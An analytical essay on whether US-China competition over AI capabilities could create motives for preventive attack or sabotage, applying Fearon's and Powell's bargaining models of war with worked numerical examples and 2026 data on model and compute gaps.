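# Preventive incentives in strategic competition over AI capabilities

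## What preventive action means in a competition over AI

Preventive action is the use of force, sabotage or similar means by a state that expects its position to worsen later, though no attack on it is imminent. The idea comes from the study of war. Some historians interpret Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 as preventive, because an American embargo was draining Japan's military strength and its leaders, who thought war was coming anyway, preferred to fight sooner. Researchers now ask whether competition over advanced artificial intelligence, chiefly between the United States and China, could create the same motive. A government that expected a rival to gain an overwhelming capability from AI might attack the data centres where it was being developed, or go to war, even if both governments would do better under a deal. The deal may fail because the side that is growing stronger cannot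 bind itself to keep it, which political scientists call the commitment problem.

A state acts pre-emptively, rather than preventively, when it believes that the other side is about to strike and strikes first. Governments often describe preventive wars as pre-emptive, in part because most lawyers regard preventive war as illegal. Israel described its June 2025 attack on Iran this way, though it chose the timing and aimed to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. With AI the two are usually easy to tell apart, since a company training a model looks nothing like an army massing on a border. Almost any attack on an AI project would be preventive. The exception would be one ordered by a leader who believed that a rival had a finished system and meant to use it in an attack within days.

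In ordinary competition, a state improves its own capability by funding more research, building more data centres or hiring away foreign engineers, and leaves its rival's capability intact. Two current practices are closer to preventive action. American export controls keep advanced chips out of China to slow a rival down. The other practice is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers in September 2026 of using distillation to extract capabilities from American models. Neither practice involves force or sabotage, and distillation leaves the original model working as before. Export controls may also give the state they hold back a preventive motive of its own.

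The forms of preventive action run roughly as follows, from least to most severe:

1. Covert cyber operations, such as corrupting a rival's training code or disabling the cooling of a data centre. The victim may take the damage for a bug.
2. Covert physical sabotage of equipment or power supplies, and the assassination of key researchers.
3. A blockade that cuts off chips or the materials for making them, most obviously around Taiwan.
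4. Open strikes with missiles or drones on data centres, power plants or chip factories.
5. War against the rival state itself, to stop it from rebuilding what it lost.

A state cannot credibly threaten to punish an attacker it cannot identify. Karl Mueller makes a related observation in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He notes that a large strike would be obvious, while cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination might stay hidden. Covert options therefore carry the least risk of retaliation, and the best-known proposal for deterrence through sabotage, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), starts with them.

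### What the competition is over

The United States and China compete over compute (the computing power used to train and run AI models), over frontier models (the most capable at any given time), and over putting those models to work in their economies and armed forces. A state can lead in one of these and trail in another, but commentators often conflate them, as Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, complains in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Qian disputes, for example, the claim that China will win because it generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian argues that industry consumes almost two-thirds of that power and that China lacks the advanced chips and memory to turn the rest into useful compute.

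Private firms own nearly all the leading AI models, yet governments treat these models as national assets, partly because the same model serves both civilian and military ends. In July 2026, British and American government testers had Kimi K3, a general-purpose model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, try to break into a simulated corporate network. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. Real targets would be harder because the simulated network had no active defenders, but a firm that sells a model for coding help is still selling some capacity for cyberattack.

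US government actions fit this view. The White House's AI Action Plan directs CAISI, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to evaluate Chinese frontier models and assess the state of international competition, according to its parent agency, NIST. DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that in June 2026 the US government allowed only citizens to use two of Anthropic's top models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) cites a Reuters report that by August the White House was drafting plans to make other countries pick a side in the AI competition. The idea of national capability has a limit, because the best-known Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone, including Americans, can download and run them. It is hard to call a lead a strategic asset when a country shares it with everyone, though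 the country keeps the skill and chips that produced it.

### AGI and decisive strategic advantage

Much of the argument about where this competition might end depends on two terms, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, though definitions differ in the details. The editors of the collection by Kreps and colleagues let each contributor choose a definition and found that most included some autonomy as well as breadth and human-level performance. Superintelligence usually means AI well beyond AGI.

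A decisive strategic advantage is the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes against all rivals and to keep that ability. This requires far more than being ahead, since a state with better models, a richer economy and a stronger conventional army would still lack such an advantage if a rival could destroy its cities. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that anyone who believes superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage should expect a race to raise the risk of great-power war. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that premise because he thinks AGI will neither permit a reliable disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear state nor supply a perfect defence against one. Mueller in effect replies that the belief could start a war just as easily if it were false.

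### How far ahead the United States is

On most measures, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by roughly four to eight months during 2026. Analysts estimate this gap by taking a Chinese model's score and checking how much earlier an American model first reached it.

An index of general capability from Epoch AI, a research group that compiles data on the industry, shows American models continuously at the frontier since 2023. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, in data through about the end of 2025. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind. By July the lag looked shorter. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, performed about as well overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December, a lag of roughly six months. On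 cyber tasks it matched a model from February.

After Kimi K3 came out, Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi third in the world in July. The Korea Times reported that it had fallen to ninth by mid-September, behind newer American models. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

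Comparing open-weight and closed models offers a rough cross-check, because the strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the strongest closed ones American. Since January 2026, open models have lagged by an average of four months on Epoch AI's general index. For cyber skills alone, Barry puts the lag at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten.

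Some analysts see a much smaller gap. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the American lead at 3% in October, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7% in April, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). These percentages are hard to interpret. Bloomberg's rests on one benchmark, LiveBench, where DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4, and scores bunch together when a test is easy for every model. The gap also depends heavily on the test. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on one set of high-school mathematics problems, against 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but only 41.7% against 78% on a software benchmark that CAISI keeps private. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong forum analysis,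 concluded that public benchmarks understate the distance between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

Measured in months, the gap between American and Chinese models has fluctuated within its old range, and nobody has shown a steady trend in either direction. A strong Chinese release narrows it, and the next few American releases widen it again. The middle of 2026 favoured China, and the autumn looks better for the United States. These figures all describe models that outsiders can test, but a government worried about a rival's secret project would want to know what the laboratories have not released.

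The compute gap is far larger. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Smuggling makes the Chinese figure uncertain. Epoch's estimates of compute smuggled through 2025 range from the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips, and the middle estimate would be about a third of all China's compute. Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out, so the location of chips doesn't always show who is using them.

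The trend in compute seems to favour the United States. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Chinese laboratories have still stayed within months of the frontier through skilled engineering and, if the US agencies are right, distillation. How long they can keep doing so is one of the larger unknowns in the subject.

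### Three expectations and four variables

These numbers can give a state a preventive motive in more than one way. It may fear gradually losing a relative position it now holds. Americans who conclude from Kimi K3's July ranking that the US lead is vanishing are reasoning this way.

A state may instead expect its rival to weaken. American officials who trust the compute figures could conclude that their position will improve, which is a reason to wait. The danger then is that Chinese leaders see the same figures, decide that their own chances will only get worse, and take preventive action.

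The last possibility is a sudden shift that would decide the competition. Michael Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that if either government thinks the other is on the verge of superintelligence, it may expect economic, technological and military subjugation, and that great powers facing such threats have sometimes launched preventive wars. A seven-month lead is a modest commercial advantage if AI improves steadily, but it could determine the outcome if a decisive breakthrough happens within those months. That may be why no one Qian asked in Washington had a clear answer about how far ahead of China would be far enough.

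*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, sets out four variables that help in judging whether any of these fears would lead to an attack. The first is the character of the power shift: how large it would be, how fast it would come and whether the loser could recover. The second is how effective the preventive options would be. Wrecking a data centre achieves little if the rival has copies of the model elsewhere and can resume work in a few weeks. The third is the harm that acting could bring, including retaliation, economic damage and, between nuclear powers, national destruction. The fourth is how inevitable conflict seems. A leader who is sure that war is coming compares an attack now with a later war on worse terms, rather than with lasting peace, and may find attacking now attractive even when the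 odds are poor.

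## Why a state that expects to weaken may attack now

A leader who weighs an attack now against a worse war later is leaving out the possibility of a deal. Wars kill people and wreck property, so both sides would do better to agree on roughly the division of territory or influence that a war would produce. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) called this the central puzzle about war and asked what stops governments from finding the deal. Much of the field now starts from the same question. According to *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan 2025), the idea of war as a failure of bargaining has replaced the older picture of states seeking victory in widely used textbooks.

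Fearon illustrates the puzzle with two players who have to divide $100. They can also go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each player (half of $100, less $20), so both prefer any split that leaves each of them with more than $30. Political scientists call this set of splits the bargaining range. Here it is $40 wide, which equals the combined cost of war.

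Some familiar explanations of war don't solve this puzzle. No world government exists to stop states from fighting, and a state may expect to gain more from a war than it would lose, but in both cases a deal that is better than war could still be available. The usual account of preventive war also doesn't explain why the rising state, which should be anxious to avoid a war while it is still weak, doesn't offer its rival enough concessions to prevent one.

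Fearon argues that rational governments can fail to reach a deal for two main reasons. The first is that leaders know more than their rivals about their own strength and resolve and have reasons to bluff, so each side may misjudge what the other would accept. The second is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even when both governments know everything relevant. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that ignorance alone is a poor explanation for some wars. Britain became more certain of Hitler's aims during 1939, and it fought because it was unwilling to accept them.

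### A promise that the rising state cannot make

Suppose two states divide a good worth 1 a year, such as control of a territory or influence over a region. The declining state would win a war with probability p1 this year and with a lower probability, p2, in any later year. The winner takes the whole good forever. War reduces the declining state's payoff by c a year, equivalent to a single large loss spread evenly over time. Both states value a payoff next year at δ times the same payoff this year, where the discount factor δ is slightly below 1. Fearon writes the model with the rising state's chances of winning and a one-off loss, but the result is the same.

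A payoff of 1 every year forever is worth 1/(1 − δ) today. The declining state's war value, which is its expected payoff from fighting now, net of costs, is therefore (p1 − c)/(1 − δ).

To prevent the war, the rising state can hand over the whole good this year, which is worth 1. It has nothing more to give this year. From next year it will be stronger, and it will then offer only the minimum that keeps the declining state from fighting, which is p2 − c a year. It may promise today to be more generous, but nobody can make it keep that promise. The declining state can therefore expect at most 1 + δ(p2 − c)/(1 − δ) from peace. Comparing the two values shows that it prefers war now when

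p1 − δp2 > (1 − δ)(1 + c).

Suppose the discount factor δ is 0.9, the declining state's chance of winning a war now, p1, is 0.60, and the cost of war, c, is 0.10. The stream of benefits is then worth 10, and war costs the equivalent of one year of the good. War now is worth (0.60 − 0.10) × 10, or 5.0, to the declining state. Peace is worth at most 1 + 9(p2 − 0.10), where p2 is its chance of winning next year. If its chances held steady at 0.60, peace could be worth as much as 5.5, and a deal would be easy to reach. If they were about to fall to 0.40, the best possible deal would be worth 3.7, and the declining state would attack. No deal can prevent an attack if p2 is below about 0.54.

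A drop of six percentage points is enough to cause war here because the rising state has only one year in which to compensate the declining state. War is worth 0.50 a year to the declining state, so receiving the whole good this year gives it 0.50 more than war would. That gain has to cover the shortfall in every later year, and it is enough for only about 0.056 a year, which is less than the 0.06 drop. The pace of the shift matters because a gradual decline would let the rising state offer compensation every year.

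The two governments in this example agree about the odds, and each knows what the other wants. Neither wishes the other harm. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it would later have to accept, not a later attack. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would have gained a great deal of leverage over American oil supplies, though it still would not have invaded the United States. A government could likewise have a motive to stop a rival's AI project simply because it expected much worse terms on Taiwan or trade once the project succeeded, even if it didn't expect the rival ever to attack.

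The declining state also has a commitment problem. If it could commit now to fighting next year rather than accepting worse terms, the rising state would gain no leverage from its growth, and an attack this year would be pointless. But next year fighting will be a bad option, slightly worse than giving in, so a threat to fight then isn't credible.

Several writers on AI have adopted this argument largely unchanged. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* considers a state on the verge of building a superweapon. Its rival might willingly offer something in exchange for a promise not to use the weapon, but would have no reason to believe the promise. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* concludes that commitment problems, more than hidden information, create a significant risk of war before any state completes a superintelligence. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, add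 that even a sincere promise may not last, because officials are replaced and their aims can change.

The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious about the First World War. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russia's army. Russia might have liked to promise not to push so hard in the Balkans that it endangered Austria-Hungary, but a stronger Russia would have done so anyway, and Austria-Hungary would have had to accept it. Still, the Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. The preventive motive made them more willing to risk war, but it probably did not cause the war by itself.

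### When no division can keep the peace

In Fearon's model, the rising state makes all the offers. Once it has grown stronger, it offers the declining state just enough to keep it from fighting and keeps everything the two save by avoiding war. A real rising state might be less ruthless or a worse negotiator, so Powell looks for the point at which even the most generous believable promise would fail to prevent an attack.

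The rising state will never accept less than it could get by fighting, so it cannot credibly promise to. It could, however, settle for exactly that amount and leave everything else to the declining state. Call the rising state's war value R1 now and R2 next year, the declining state's war value now D1, and the value of the whole good B. War is certain when

δR2 − R1 > B − (R1 + D1).

The left side is the increase in the rising state's war value, after discounting. The right side is everything the two states save by not fighting.

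Suppose that war costs the rising state 0.10 a year as well. The good is worth 10 in total (B), and war today is worth 5 to the declining state (D1). The rising state has a 0.40 chance of winning today, so war is worth 3 to it (R1), and peace saves the remaining 2. If the declining state's chance of winning later (p2) falls to 0.30, war will be worth 6 to the rising state (R2), or 5.4 in today's terms. That is 2.4 more than war is worth to it now. Because this increase exceeds the 2 that peace saves, no division of the good can keep the peace. The same is true whenever p2 is below about 0.34.

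The thresholds of 0.54 and 0.34 differ only because of which state gets the later gains from peace. Those gains equal the two states' combined costs of war, 0.20 a year. The deal fails if p2 is below 0.54 when the rising state gets all the gains, below 0.34 when the declining state does, and below about 0.44 when they split them evenly. If p2 is between 0.34 and 0.54, peace depends on how the states would bargain after the shift. The declining state has to guess the terms of that bargain now, and a pessimistic government will plan for the harshest ones.

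Powell shows that the same condition covers pre-emptive war. When striking first brings a large advantage, a state that keeps negotiating instead of attacking gives that advantage to its rival, in effect causing a sudden shift in power against itself.

### How much war has to cost

Burdette and Demelash say that the harm an attack could cause is one of the factors that decide whether a state acts. The model can show how much harm is enough to change that decision. With δ held at 0.9 and p1 at 0.60, the table shows how far the declining state's chances must fall before a deal fails.

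| Cost of war to each side, per year | Threshold for p2 if the rising state keeps all later gains | Threshold for p2 if the declining state gets all later gains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| 0.30 | 0.52 | No fall is enough |
| 0.50 | No fall is enough | No fall is enough |

When the rising state keeps all the gains, raising the cost of war from 0.10 to 0.30 barely reduces the declining state's incentive to attack. A costlier war makes attacking now less attractive, but this is almost cancelled out because the declining state would also be less willing to resist later, which lets the rising state demand more.

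The costs of war stop cancelling when the rising state has nothing left to take. The declining state receives the whole good this year, so peace is worth at least 1 to it even if it gets nothing afterwards. When war costs 0.50 a year, fighting is worth (0.60 − 0.50) × 10, which is also 1. At any higher cost, the declining state prefers peace even if it expects to lose everything from next year on. In general, it has no motive to attack once the annual cost of war, c, reaches p1 − (1 − δ).

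Fearon points out that the cost of war in these formulas, c, is relative to what is at stake. A war that did little damage would still have a high c if the two states had little to gain from winning it. The prospect of nuclear retaliation raises c enormously, but a government that thinks its survival depends on stopping a rival's AI will value the stake far more highly, which lowers c again. People who call such a war unthinkable and people who call the stakes too high to lose therefore disagree about the size of c.

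### What the model leaves out

A leader may profit from a war that hurts the country. Fearon sets this possibility aside by treating each state as a single actor, in order to find out whether war can be rational at all, but Powell also models the case where leaders' interests differ from the country's. Suppose that a state would win a war with probability 0.60 and that fighting would destroy a fifth of the good. The state as a whole should accept any share above 0.48, and its rival would concede up to 0.68. Now suppose that the faction in power keeps 80% of whatever the state gets and the faction out of power gets the rest. If the rulers have an even chance of staying in office after a deal and a 90% chance after a victory, they will refuse any share below 0.71. Their rival won't concede that much, so the two countries fight even if the balance of power between them isn't shifting.

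A related objection is that peace has costs too. In the basic model, war is costly but arming is free. Powell adds the cost of arming and finds that a state may attack simply because deterring its rival indefinitely is too expensive. If two very patient states each spend 6% of their combined resources on their armed forces every year, and a war would cost the equivalent of 10% a year, at least one of them prefers to fight. In 1953, President Eisenhower thought the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but he similarly worried that the expense might eventually drive his country to war or dictatorship. The United States paid for deterrence for decades without either happening, which suggests that leaders tolerate a costly stand-off for longer than this calculation implies. A government in an expensive AI race could be tempted to attack for the same reason, even if it were not falling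 behind.

The model also barely covers contests that only one side can win, and a decisive strategic advantage looks like one, since two rivals can't both hold it. Powell argues that they could still toss a weighted coin instead of fighting. In the example above, a coin that gave the declining state the whole good with probability 0.60 would be worth 6.0 to it, against 5.0 from a war with the same odds. In practice, the loser would refuse to honour the result, so the commitment problem is still the real obstacle.

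I find the assumption that war settles everything harder to defend.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that no existing version of the commitment problem meets the historian Geoffrey Blainey's standard that a theory of why wars start should also explain why they end. A state that fights because it can't trust its rival's promises has no obvious reason to trust them any more at the peace talks. One possible answer is that the fighting destroys whatever was making the rival stronger, but this works only if the damage lasts.

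In the base example, let p2 be 0.40, so that peace is worth at most 3.7 to the declining state and a war that settles the dispute permanently is worth 5.0. Suppose instead that victory gives the declining state the whole good for only a few years, after which its rival recovers and imposes the terms it would have imposed anyway, while defeat still means losing everything. If victory holds the rival back for three years, war is worth only about 1.9. It would have to hold the rival back for 12 years before war became the better choice. A covert attack on a data centre would involve far smaller losses than a war, so it might be worthwhile even if the delay were shorter, but anyone who proposes one should be able to say how long it would delay the rival.

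*War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Fearon concedes part of this. States can never fully bind themselves, so that fact alone cannot explain why one crisis ends in war and another does not. The size of the power shift and the cost of fighting have to explain the difference. The thresholds are therefore much more useful for judging which of two situations is more dangerous than for predicting a war.

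### Bargaining over power itself

In the examples so far, the rising state can offer land or money but cannot slow its own rise. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, considers this implausible because states often negotiate over weapons, troop positions and other sources of strength. In his model, the two states can divide their military resources as well as the disputed territory, and they never fight, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been.

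The base example shows why a rising state can gain by holding itself back. Suppose the rising state is on course to push p2 down to 0.40, which would provoke a war worth 3.0 to the rising state. It could instead give up enough weapons to keep p2 at 0.55. If it also hands over the whole good this year, the declining state gets 5.05 from peace and has no reason to attack. The rising state gets 4.95, far more than the 3.0 it could expect from the war.

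Chadefaux gives good historical examples of states accepting limits on their power. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul kept his navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the fast-growing American fleet, among others, and involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. After the Second World War, France and Germany put their coal and steel under a common authority, partly because arms control in the 1930s had failed to contain Germany. Chadefaux also suspects that many such bargains leave no trace, since a state that expects trouble may never build the weapons. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test.

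Chadefaux acknowledges that this solution can fail. Some capabilities, such as a first nuclear weapon, cannot be divided, so a state may be unable to give up just the right amount. A state that disarms to reassure one rival also weakens itself against others. Voters and soldiers may punish leaders for concessions. After Japan's prime minister Hamaguchi signed another naval agreement in 1930, an assassin tried to kill him. Knowledge and experience are nearly impossible to hand over, but Chadefaux argues that they are of little military use without material resources, which states can trade.

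His hardest case is a source of power that also produces wealth. He suggests that China might not slow its economic growth simply to reassure its neighbours. He shows that war becomes possible again in such cases if the two states differ in how much they value the future, because an impatient rising state won't make large sacrifices now for later peace. Compute is like a battleship in that it is physical and governments can divide it into small amounts. But the chips that train a military model also run hospitals and businesses, so a government that gave them up would also give up growth.

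The risk of preventive war also depends on what causes the shift in power. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro summarises work with Alexandre Debs which holds that economic growth rarely produces large, rapid shifts and that most come from military investments a state chooses to make. If rivals can see such an investment perfectly, the state knows it would provoke an attack and doesn't make it. Preventive war therefore requires some uncertainty about what the state is doing. This account would fit an AI project built for military dominance well, but not a commercial boom that happened to produce the same capability, because no government would have decided on the shift and none could easily stop it.

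## Slow erosion, sudden shifts and shifts that end the dispute

A government could lose as much power to a rival's commercial AI boom over ten years as to a secret military project over a few months. The secret project is much more likely to provoke an attack, because the rising state has too little time to offer compensation. In the previous section's base example, the declining state has a 0.60 chance of winning a war today, war costs each side 0.10 a year, and a payoff next year is worth 0.9 of the same payoff now. The disputed good is worth 10 in total, and a war is worth 5.0 to the declining state.

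Suppose the declining state's chance of winning is about to drop by 10 percentage points, to 0.50, and stay there. The best deal it can get is the whole good this year, worth 1, followed by terms worth 3.6 today. Peace is therefore worth at most 4.6 to the state, and it attacks.

If the same 10 points disappear over five years, at 2 points a year, the deal still holds. A war next year will still be worth 4.8, or 4.32 today, so the rising state can match the 5.0 by handing over 0.68 of the good this year. It can hand over a similar amount every year until the decline stops.

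As before, one year's good can make up for a fall of about 5.6 points. In a longer decline, this limit applies to each year, so peace is possible if a fall of 20 points takes four years, but not if it takes three.

All this assumes that the rising state compensates the declining one. If the declining state went on receiving 0.50 of the good, peace would be worth 4.82 to it, and a loss of just 2 points a year would be enough to make it attack. It is hard to find a government offering its rival such compensation over AI. American export controls, if anything, take something away from a country already falling behind on the compute figures.

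### Slow shifts that add up

Krainin (2015) shows that relatively slow shifts can cause a preventive war if they persist, though the war may come only after a delay. This result connects bargaining models with power transition theory, an older school that explains great-power wars by the long rise of a challenger. The example can produce both this result and a speed limit, although the two seem to contradict each other.

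The limit of 5.6 points applies when the rising state will later drive the hardest possible bargain. A declining state that expected to keep all the later gains from peace could tolerate a fall of almost 26 points in a single year, so one fall of 12 points would not cause a war. Four such falls in consecutive years would, because they would leave the declining state with a 0.12 chance of winning. Its rival could then expect 7.8 from a war, or about 5.1 in today's terms, and cannot credibly promise to settle for less. That leaves at most 4.9 for the declining state, slightly less than it would get by fighting at once.

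A more patient government is more likely to go to war over a gradual decline. If next year's payoff is worth 0.97 of this year's instead of 0.9, the limit drops from 5.6 points a year to about 1.5, and the decline of 2 points a year now leads to war. The more patient government values the whole stream at 33 times a year's worth of the good rather than 10, so a single year's worth is small compensation.

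The fastest shift a deal can survive therefore depends on how the two sides would bargain later and how far ahead they look. With the original numbers, a shift of 2 points a year does not lead to war, however long it continues.

### Why a state can wait for a distant shift

Suppose instead that the balance holds steady for four years and then falls by 10 points in the fifth. In year four, the declining state faces the same choice between a peace worth 4.6 and a war worth 5.0, and it attacks. It has no reason to attack in year one, because it can take its share of the good for three years and still fight before the fall. Waiting is worth exactly as much as attacking now if the state gets half the good in each of those years, and about 5.3 if it gets 0.60 a year. The rising state would willingly concede the extra share, because it also wants to put off the costs of war.

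Generous concessions in the early years do not prevent the later war, though, because by year four they have already been made and the declining state still does better by fighting.

Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, analyse the same decision when nobody knows when the shift will come. In their model, one state has a new weapon and the other has some chance of acquiring it in each period. If that chance grows over time, so does the value of attacking relative to waiting. The state with the weapon may therefore delay war until its rival is close to acquiring it, even though the rival might succeed sooner than expected.

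Bas and Coe suggest that American leaders may have done nothing to stop the Soviet bomb after 1945 because they thought they had time. In June 1946, President Truman wrote himself a note that included the words "drop one on Stalin", and senior officials seriously discussed a preventive attack. Historians usually explain the decision not to attack by the losses such a war would bring or by moral objections to it. Bas and Coe add that American intelligence expected a Soviet test around 1953, with a low probability of one in 1951 or 1952, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

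The military build-up that followed gives this account some support. Officials had said that the United States was too weak to fight the Soviet Union, but after it began rearming in 1950, it reached the strength they wanted in about two years. It could have rearmed earlier if they had thought it urgent. However, a government that never intended to attack would also have put off rearming, and Bas and Coe acknowledge that their model cannot show which explanation is right.

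In New Zealand's Musket Wars, by contrast, northern Māori tribes attacked while they had the advantage. They had obtained guns from European traders in the early nineteenth century, and they could see that their neighbours would soon get guns from arriving ships too. They also risked fairly few losses in attacking people without guns. The wars continued for almost 30 years, and by some estimates New Zealand's native population fell by more than a quarter.

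Waiting only makes sense if an attack will still work later. In the example, the declining state's position depends on the value of a war, which can drop even if the rival's AI doesn't improve. If the rival is moving its data centres underground and this will cut the chance of a successful attack from 0.60 to 0.50, the effect is the same as that of any other 10-point fall. The effect is also the same if the rival is about to gain the means to retaliate, raising the attacker's costs from 0.10 to 0.20. If either change is due next year, the declining state has a motive to attack now, though the AI system it fears may be years away. Better defences would eventually make an attack pointless, but the period in which the rival builds them could be dangerous.

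### When the loser has no bargaining power left

A decisive strategic advantage would leave the other side with no chance of winning a war. That side would lose 1.0 by fighting and gain nothing, so it would have to accept any terms, even getting nothing. The most it can expect from peace is the whole good for one last year, which is worth 1.0, compared with 5.0 for a war fought before the shift.

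| Shift in power | Year of decision | Best available peace | War that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points a year for five years | One | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| 10 points in year two | One | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| 10 points in year five | One | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| 10 points in year five | Four | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Loss of all bargaining power in year five | One | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Loss of all bargaining power in year five | Four | 1.0 | 5.0 |

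The table shows that even the prospect of total defeat gives a state no reason to attack four years ahead, provided it knows the date of the shift and can still attack later. The motive is strongest in the last year before the shift, when war is better than peace by 4.0 rather than 0.4. It disappears after the shift, because the loser can no longer gain anything by fighting.

No government will know when the shift will come, so the declining state has to weigh the loss by its probability. If the rising state hands over the whole good this year, it can keep the peace for another year as long as the chance of a 10-point fall next year is below about 56%. For a shift that would end the dispute, the limit is about 11%. If the rising state offers only 0.60 of the good, these limits drop to about 11% and 2%. A leader who saw even a small chance that a rival would win outright within a year might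 therefore refuse to wait, whereas misjudging the date of an ordinary decline by a year does relatively little harm.

How long the shift lasts also matters. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning will drop to 0.40, but it expects to catch up later, and its rival will take the whole good in the meantime. If the rival's lead lasts one year, peace can be worth up to 5.05 to the declining state, and a deal is possible. If the lead lasts two years, peace is worth at most 4.6, and the declining state attacks. By this reasoning, a lead of several months in AI is tolerable only if the follower is confident of closing it.

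A leader with a temporary advantage might itself be tempted to attack. In this example, it would have a reason to attack before its lead ran out if the other side's chance of winning had dropped below 0.35. A large temporary lead is therefore less reassuring than a small one, because the leader has more reason to make it permanent by force.

### Why some conflicts drag on

Slow erosion, by contrast, lets the rivalry continue. After losing 2 points a year for five years, the declining state still has an even chance of winning a war, and it can still bargain. A later burst of progress could create the preventive motive again.

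*Persistent Fighting and Shifting Power* (Powell 2012) models factions that compete while one of them consolidates its hold on a state. They fight when the distribution of power is shifting rapidly, partly because fighting holds the shift back. They make deals when power is stable or shifting slowly, and start fighting again if the shift speeds up. If consolidation is slow enough, one side can end up in control without any fighting. Powell also finds that fighting now rather than later can reduce the total losses from fighting.

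For this reason, a campaign of sabotage could last a long time. Suppose the two states in the base example share the gains from peace evenly, so that the declining state gets 0.60 of the good while its chance of winning is 0.60. Its chance is about to fall to 0.40, but it can hold the balance steady for a year through sabotage, at a loss of 0.05. If sabotage works every year, it is worth 5.5 to the declining state, compared with 5.0 for a full-scale war and 4.6 for the best possible deal. The state will face the same choice next year and decide the same way. If the rising state slowed down so that the declining state's chance would fall only to 0.55, a deal would be worth almost 6.0 and the sabotage would stop. The sabotage would also stop if it no longer worked, and the declining state would then have to choose between a larger war and a worse position.

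Civil wars show that conflicts can go on like this. Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* cites figures from Fearon's research showing that a quarter of civil wars last ten years or more and a tenth last more than 25. They continue even though, after years of fighting, the two sides know each other's strength fairly well. But factions in a civil war rarely have nuclear weapons. A campaign of sabotage between the United States and China would carry a risk of escalation every year, and the cost of 0.05 does not include that risk.

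The pace of a shift may also be a choice. In *Monopolizing Violence and Consolidating Power*, Powell (2013) models a government that decides in each period how much to offer an armed opposition and how fast to consolidate its own power. A rising state in the AI competition could similarly develop its systems at full speed and risk an attack, or go slowly enough that its rival would prefer a deal.

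Power can also shift back and forth. Earlier models assumed that every change would favour the same side, but Bas and Coe allow either state to acquire the new weapon first. When neither has it, each state's motive to attack depends on the average shift it expects. If both are equally likely to gain the same advantage, that average is zero and neither has much reason to attack. This is mildly reassuring for the AI competition, where the gap between American and Chinese AI models has repeatedly narrowed and widened.

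The reassurance is weaker if each side expects that whoever gets the weapon first will go to war to keep it. Expecting that war makes the future less valuable to both, so the side with the worse prospects may prefer to fight now. In Fearon's model, the declining state fears only the peace it would later have to accept, but here it can rationally fear an attack as well.

### What the statistics can test

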